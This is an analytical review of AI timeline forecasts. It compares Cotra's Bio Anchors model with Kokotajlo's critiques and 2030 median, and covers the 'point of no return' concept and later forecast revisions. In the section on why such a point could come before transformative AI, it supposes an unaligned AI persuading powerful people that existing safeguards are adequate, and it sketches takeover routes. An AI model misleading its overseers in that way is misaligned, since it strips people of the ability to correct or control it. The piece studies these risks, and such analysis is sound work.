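
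*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that a bad input was not the method's only flaw. Multiplying rough guesses works well if each is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel. Five such guesses typically give an answer within a factor of five. But it fails if the forecaster doesn't understand one of the quantities at all, and averaging over several anchors then hides the problem. The reply's main example is the evolution anchor, where most of the computation comes from nematodes that had no obvious part in producing human intelligence.

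The reply also disputes Alexander's claim that no paradigm shift has occurred, citing test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations of GPT had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter answered that long computations soon cost more than hiring a person, so the gain doesn't change the long-run trend much.

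Test-time compute complicates Cotra's measure. If a smaller model can match a larger one by using more compute each time it runs, the training requirement falls, but part of the compute has shifted from training to use. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may be this shift. Such a shift still brings TAI closer in her model, which counts only training compute.

The objection about poorly understood quantities also applies, to some extent, to the starting point. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a point from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, about Cotra's estimate that artificial systems were about 2.5 OOMs less efficient than the brain. Cotra had based it partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which have little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later. A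 ten-year error in the date an estimate applies to changes the requirement by roughly one OOM at Cotra's rates, but by 4.5 OOMs at the rate measured for language models. A faster decline therefore makes it much more important to know which year's methods the estimate describes.

### The point of no return

Kokotajlo's last disagreement was about what to forecast. Cotra defines TAI more precisely as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Kokotajlo thinks the important date is AI-PONR, the point of no return when people working to reduce AI risk lose most of their power to do so. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he argues that if someone chooses a career that will take fifteen years to have any effect, and the point of no return is ten years away, it doesn't help them that TAI comes later.

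He gives three examples of how this could happen while people still appear to be in charge:

- A laboratory has a superhuman system that it keeps contained. Nobody knows how to align it, and competitors are about to build their own and can't be persuaded of the danger in time.
- Weaker AI systems make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing development down.
- Persuasion tools make public debate so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously.

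A critic objected that influence declines gradually and that there may be no particular day on which it runs out. Someone pessimistic about alignment could say that most of it had already been lost. Kokotajlo answered that he meant influence relative to what people have now, so the point of no return comes when they have lost most of their current influence. He offered to label the single date as a simplification. This definition keeps the concept useful for planning, but it makes forecasts hard to score, because people could disagree for years about whether the point had passed.

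### Why it could come before TAI

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the AI abilities that cause a point of no return could arrive before the ones that speed up the economy. Faster growth requires AI that can do many jobs more cheaply than people can, but a political faction might get all the strategic advice it needs from one system that costs a million dollars a day to run. An unaligned system might bring one about without defeating humanity, just by convincing powerful people that the existing safeguards are adequate, which many respected experts would already be saying.

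He also argues that new abilities could take years to affect growth, because new products need factories and established firms resist competition, and that governments might keep the best systems to themselves. These are good reasons not to wait for growth statistics, but they don't separate AI-PONR from TAI as Cotra defines it. Her definition depends on what the software would do if people used it wherever it was profitable, so TAI can arrive before anyone builds the factories. His argument about expensive systems does separate the two, because using a million-dollar adviser for ordinary work isn't profitable.

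Kokotajlo also draws on history: by 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth only picked up strongly around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy and accepts that a point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. Christiano still expected growth to come first, partly because companies might develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier technologies, leaving time for those products to affect the economy before much better systems existed.

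In Cotra's model, the compute requirement depends on which event is forecast. If a system that writes persuasive text is enough to cause a point of no return (AI-PONR), short-horizon training might suffice, even if TAI needs a long horizon. A forecaster could then agree with Cotra about how much compute TAI requires and still put most of the probability for AI-PONR on much lower amounts.

### The exchange with Karnofsky

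Kokotajlo discussed the odds in the comments under Holden Karnofsky's post defending Bio Anchors. Karnofsky thought TAI by 2036 was at least 10% likely, but he had little sympathy for estimates above 50%, because every story he had heard needed several uncertain things to go right. Kokotajlo replied that he would be mildly surprised if AI-PONR had not happened by 2036. He thought the sceptics were the ones who needed several things to go their way, since any one of many routes to AI-PONR would be enough.

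Karnofsky objected that people could have listed many possible routes in 1970 or 1990 too. GPT-3 had been available for over a year and was within a factor of 1,000 of the size of a human brain, yet nobody seemed to have got it to do an economically relevant task in anything like the way a person does. Kokotajlo answered that several of the routes had only become plausible with deep learning, and that one year was too short a test. He then imagined that it was 2030, that algorithms, hardware and spending had improved at Cotra's rates, and that scaling laws still held. On those assumptions he gave each route a probability:

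| Route to AI-PONR by 2030 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A task that can cause it turns out to need only short-horizon training | 65% |
| A model smaller than a brain learns such a task from longer episodes | 20% |
| A brain-sized model with short-horizon training generalises to such a task | 60% |
| Several models split the task between them | 25% |
| New algorithms make long-horizon training far more efficient | 33% |
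| A scaled-up EfficientZero works on much more complex problems | 20% |

Kokotajlo's 65% combines 50% for persuasion, 25% for accelerating research and 15% for tasks he hadn't thought of. He based the 33% on a count of about two paradigm shifts in sixty years of AI research. It is the closest he came to estimating faster algorithmic progress, though it describes a sudden jump rather than a yearly rate. He also imagined scaling up EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from two hours of play, by spending $10 billion on a computer a million times bigger and running it for 100 days instead of one. That would allow 22 years of experience and a model with a thousand times as many parameters.

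He judged that all this came to about 80%. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be

1 − (0.35 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.67 × 0.80) ≈ 95%

If the less likely routes could only work when the most likely one did, the total would be 65%. His figure is halfway between the two totals, which is reasonable because the routes have a lot in common. Most of them lead to the same few tasks, so if persuasion can't cause a point of no return and AI can't speed up research much, several fail together. Splitting up a task also works better if the individual models generalise well. The 80% assumed that Cotra's trends and the scaling laws would continue. It was not his forecast for 2030, for which he also wanted to defer somewhat to people such as Karnofsky and Cotra.

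Karnofsky thought the probabilities were too high. He pointed out that EfficientZero needs little real experience because it simulates much more, so it saves data but not compute. Kokotajlo agreed that he needed to think about this more.

They disagreed most about persuasion. Karnofsky thought a persuasion tool would have to be able to make more than half the population do whatever its owner wanted. Building one, he thought, would probably require scientific advances that would count as a separate route. He noted that there was already plenty of ideological strife. He also expected media companies to keep using AI to hold people's attention, because attention is easier to measure than changed beliefs and pays for itself.

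Kokotajlo had in mind a more ordinary scenario, in which propaganda and censorship would keep getting cheaper and more effective, and the resulting strife would make governments and technology companies worse at recognising an unfamiliar danger. He thought the response to COVID already showed the problem. Karnofsky replied that societies' ability to deal with new problems had probably always fluctuated unpredictably, and that the same reasoning would have implied a point of no return from radio and television. Kokotajlo said those technologies had done serious damage by helping to make totalitarianism possible. He agreed that the internet and large-scale data collection probably mattered more than language models, and that public reasoning had recovered from bad periods before.

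That last concession limits how much the persuasion route can shorten a forecast. If public reasoning can recover, a bad period is a point of no return only when somebody builds dangerous AI before the recovery. Kokotajlo expected TAI within five years of AI-PONR, which would leave little time for recovery. Someone who accepts Cotra's date of 2050 would have to explain why a decline that began in the 2020s should last for decades.

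## The 2030 median and how both forecasts have fared

When Kokotajlo wrote his review, his median for TAI was 2030, about twenty years earlier than Cotra's. He had first posted a probability distribution in 2020, with a sharp peak, in a LessWrong thread where people forecast when advanced AI will arrive. About a year later he added there that his median had moved "a bit" earlier, to 2030.

He also put less probability on 2020 to 2025 than before, because one of those years had passed without TAI and he had learned more about how hard it is to scale up compute. Besides money, larger training runs take a lot of software engineering, and an increase of 4 OOMs or more takes new chip factories. A reader replied that the engineering effort might also grow by 4 OOMs by 2025, since the number of publicly known large language models had gone from under ten to between ten and a hundred in a year. Kokotajlo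 thought this was plausible but said he didn't know. If his median still moved earlier, the years after 2030 must have lost probability too, leaving his forecast more concentrated on the years just before 2030.

### How he arrived at 2030

In a discussion at the end of 2025, Kokotajlo recalled changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was more correct and getting a median of about 2030, though he noted that he was speaking from memory. Closer to the time, he had reported that his version of her model gave a median of 2031 with all the weight on the short-horizon anchor. But he put only half his weight on that anchor and 30% on the medium and long horizons, so his full mixture probably had a median a little after 2031, unless he changed other inputs later.

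His comments under *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* offer a way to check the date without relying on his memory. He was "quite confident" of TAI by 2030 if 6 extra OOMs were enough, and thought it would still probably come by then if it took 8, or 10^31 FLOP. Reading "quite confident" as 95% and "probably" as 70%, which are guesses, gives

P(TAI by 2030) ≈ 0.95 × P(R ≤ 10^29) + 0.70 × P(10^29 < R ≤ 10^31)

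where R is the 2020 compute requirement. Kokotajlo had 90% of his probability below 10^35 FLOP. Spread evenly over the twelve OOMs, that puts 45% at or below 10^29 and another 15% between 10^29 and 10^31, and the sum comes to 53%. Starting from 80% instead, it comes to 47%. So a median of 2030 follows from what he had already published, provided the probability really does spread out that evenly.

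Cotra puts far less probability in this range. She gives the lifetime anchor 5% weight, nearly all of it below 10^31 FLOP. She gives the short-horizon anchor 20%, and its median is 10^31, so it adds about 10 percentage points. The lower tails of the other anchors bring her total at or below 10^31 to roughly 15% to 20%, and Kokotajlo needs about three times that.

### Spending and hardware prices

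The 2030 date also depends on someone being able to afford 10^31 FLOP by then. Kokotajlo said he mostly deferred to Cotra on this, with a lot of uncertainty. He noted that the price of compute had halved about every 1.5 years, but he found her slower rate of 2.5 years justifiable because Moore's law, the trend towards denser and cheaper chips, seemed to be ending. He deferred less on spending, because Cotra thought it would take decades to reach a trillion dollars and he thought it might happen by 2030.

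This seemingly minor disagreement makes a big difference to the budget. The table starts from the price of AlphaStar's training (about 10^17 FLOP per dollar) and applies Cotra's rates up to 2030. The last row uses her short-horizon rate of algorithmic progress, which makes each FLOP ten times as effective as in 2020.

| Largest project in 2030 | Cotra's spending | A trillion dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
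| Spending | $5.7 billion | $1,000 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.6 × 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| Training compute | 9 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Equivalent with 2020 methods | 9 × 10^28 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP |

The spending Cotra projected buys almost exactly the 6 extra orders of magnitude (OOMs) that Kokotajlo was confident about. Reaching 8 takes a trillion dollars, so his claim about 10^31 FLOP relies on spending, the one input on which he didn't fully defer to her. A faster fall in the compute requirement would also be enough. If the requirement falls by 4 to 5 OOMs per decade, which fits most of the later measurements, and doesn't reach a floor, Cotra's $5.7 billion project could match 10^32 FLOP or more.

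Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, pressed Kokotajlo on this in the comments. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown extremely fast for several years and then stalled. Demski pointed out that 12 OOMs would take around 75 years if growth returned to the older trend of about 2 OOMs per decade. Kokotajlo answered that he and Cotra were both assuming something like the older trend, plus extra spending if TAI was close.

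The extra spending makes the forecast a bit circular, since investors will only spend a trillion dollars if they already believe TAI is near. Smaller systems can earn enough to convince them, so the forecast could still hold. But Kokotajlo had just lowered his probability for 2020 to 2025 because of the chip factories and engineering required, and a trillion-dollar project would need a lot of both.

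### Does the model only repeat its user's opinion?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write about AI risk, attacked Cotra's approach in an essay in December 2021, about a month before the review. He later summarized his case by saying that nobody knew when AI would arrive, that her premises were clearly false, and that if he had to say which way she was wrong, her date was too late. He gave no probability distribution of his own but conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050.

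Yudkowsky (2025) returned to the subject four years later in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He argued that bad forecasts, with Cotra's as the main example, had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding, and he invited people to prove him wrong. In the discussion, Kokotajlo said he saw his work as building on Cotra's and described how he had got 2030 from her spreadsheet. The reply was that if "Biological Anchoring" can produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, Kokotajlo might as well admit that the intuition comes first and the parameters afterwards.

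Kokotajlo didn't think it had happened in that order. He said playing with the model had changed his intuitions, although it was hard to be sure what caused what. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said he used models to express, refine and sometimes change his intuitions.

The timing partly supports his critics. Kokotajlo held timelines of 20 to 30 years until about 2019, and he had posted the sharply peaked distribution by the end of 2020, when Cotra's draft had been public for less than four months. GPT-3 also came out in 2020 and could explain the change just as well. Unless he saw an early draft or was persuaded quickly, the spreadsheet probably did more to sharpen his view than to create it.

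Another commenter defended the method by comparing it with the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy. Drake's own inputs gave anything from a thousand to a hundred million, but that doesn't make the equation wrong. This is still a weak defence of a forecast, because readers can't use an equation with such uncertain inputs to decide which number to believe.

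A better defence is that only some of Cotra's inputs are matters of intuition. People can measure hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, and Crox's update with Epoch AI's measurements gave 2030 without relying on Kokotajlo's opinions. But Kokotajlo's date differed from Cotra's mostly because of how much compute TAI needs, which nobody could measure in 2021, so the objection is mostly right about that part of the disagreement. Still, using the model required him to commit to claims that other people could attack, such as having half his probability near or below 10^31 FLOP, which he could have avoided by giving only a date of 2030.

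People in the thread also disagreed about how much a weak argument should change a forecast when all the alternatives are worse. One commenter called Bio Anchors the worst way to forecast timelines apart from all the others, and thought it was better than asking yourself how close AI feels and how fast it is moving. Another answered that a crazy argument shouldn't change a forecast much even if it is the best available, because people would make crazy arguments for any date whether or not it was correct. The first commenter replied that "crazy" was too strong, and that the framework had a medium chance of being a generally good way to think about the problem. So they disagreed about how plausible the framework is, and the flexibility that Kokotajlo admired doesn't help settle that.

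### How their dates have moved

Both forecasters have changed their dates several times, as well as the event they are forecasting. An automated coder here means AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher means AI so good that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers with no AI.

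| When | Who | Event | 50% by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2020 | Cotra | Training TAI becomes affordable | 2052 |
| About a year later | Kokotajlo | TAI | 2030 |
| August 2022 | Cotra | TAI | About 2040 |
| November 2023 | Kokotajlo | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| November 2023 | Cotra | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2036 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
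| 2025 | Cotra | A milestone weaker than TAI | 2031 or 2032 |
| End of 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 |

Cotra's reasons for her 2022 revision overlap with all three points in Kokotajlo's review. She had come to think short-horizon training was more likely to be enough, which lowers the compute requirement. She also allowed for money and research effort to grow as AI became more useful, which partly matches his worry that the requirement would fall faster. And she now used a lower threshold, AI that could automate AI research and would soon bring about the rest of the transformation. This comes earlier than the event in her report, as he had wanted, but it is still a capability and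 not a point of no return.

The November 2023 figures come from a written dialogue between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. By then Cotra was closer to Kokotajlo than to Erdil, at least on when AI would be able to do the jobs, whether or not anyone had handed them over.

Cotra's 2025 median is for a milestone that people in the discussion considered substantially weaker than TAI. One of them thought TAI would take about two years longer. Cotra also gave a 25% chance of reaching the weaker milestone by 2028. Her 2020 model had given about 5% for 2028 and 9% to 11% for 2031 and 2032, so her probabilities had risen about fivefold.

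Kokotajlo's best-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story in which companies automate AI research during 2027. He and his co-authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat longer. According to co-author Eli Lifland, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and when he moved to 2028, rewriting the nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work.

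Nobody should be able to predict the direction of a well-calibrated forecaster's next revision. Cotra's revisions have all been towards earlier dates, which suggests that she updated too slowly or gave too much weight to her original model. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which looks more like good calibration, although his changing milestones make the size of each revision hard to judge. Cotra and Kokotajlo also read each other's work and follow the same evidence, so her movement towards his dates is only weak evidence that he is right.

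### New anchors in an old framework

Kokotajlo's current forecasts come from the AI Futures Model, which his group released at the end of 2025. It resembles Cotra's model, although one participant in the Open Philanthropy discussion thought it obvious that his newer models don't build on hers. As Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model still estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires and when developers will have it, but it no longer uses biological anchors to set the requirement. The original version used time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI can complete about half the time (or 80% of the time, in a stricter version). The August 2026 version adds company revenue and coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives to software engineers. For uplift, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimate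 how quickly the gain above 1x doubles and extend that trend until it reaches the level of an automated coder.

These quantities are much more closely related to the event being forecast than a nematode's neurons are, but a forecaster still has to decide what level is enough. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. So the most important threshold is still partly an intuition, though he now adjusts it in response to systems he can use.

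Cotra has since joined METR, which measures these time horizons, and has revised a forecast of her own. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January prediction that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate was noisy, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, but the model also solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. By March, she expected the longest time horizon to exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She gave no new median for TAI.

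Her reasons are also relevant to the horizon lengths in her 2020 model. She suggests that month-long software projects often consist of shorter tasks that a team can do separately. If that were completely true, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, but it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

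This is close to the "bureaucracies" of language models that Kokotajlo imagined in 2021. A task that takes months might then not need training in which each learning signal takes months to arrive. The evidence still comes mostly from software, where a program can check much of the work automatically. It is weaker evidence about jobs where nobody finds out for a year whether a decision was good.

### What can be scored by December 2026

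Neither median for TAI can be scored yet. The end of 2030 is still four years away, and a median of 2030 allows a 50% chance that TAI comes later. A friend of Cotra's made a similar point in 2025 when defending her against Yudkowsky. If she gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving between 2025 and 2036 and somebody else gave it 40%, its arrival in that period would put the other person ahead by a factor of four, or 2 bits in the usual logarithmic score, which is an advantage but not an overwhelming one.

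The same calculation works for Kokotajlo. His 50% by 2030 compares with 7.7% in Cotra's model:

TAI by the end of 2030: log₂(0.50 / 0.077) ≈ 2.7 bits in his favour

No TAI by then: log₂(0.923 / 0.50) ≈ 0.9 bits in hers

Cotra's figure is for when the training becomes affordable, and building the system would take longer, so this slightly understates the difference between them.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. They revised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, without accounting for slower growth in compute and staff. So Kokotajlo's predictions for 2025 were too aggressive, but not by enough to make a forecast of 2030 look too early. In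 August he told Lawfare, a legal and policy outlet, that superintelligence in 2030 would be "a bit of a long timeline scenario" for him.

The November revision rests mainly on one report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at under 4%. Kokotajlo and his co-authors now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar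 work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

That is a big change in a short time, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. If the overall speedup were 1.3-fold, the same 80% share would mean a speedup of only about 1.2-fold from AI. Several simple extrapolations all give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they rely on much of the same evidence.

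Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research is accelerating but objects to inferring superintelligence from this. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, and AI that is superhuman at research might still lack the data to master other kinds of work. Kokotajlo answered a similar objection about data in his review. The objection is still a reason to distinguish forecasts of automated research from forecasts of superintelligence, and a faster research pace can't settle whether it is right.

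Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also distinguishes several events that people mean when they talk about timelines, including a point of no return, which he considers possible but unlikely in 2027. In 2022, Kokotajlo wanted forecasters to predict the date of that point. We can't conclude that it is still ahead just because people appear to be in charge, since in Kokotajlo's examples they would still appear to be in charge after it had passed.
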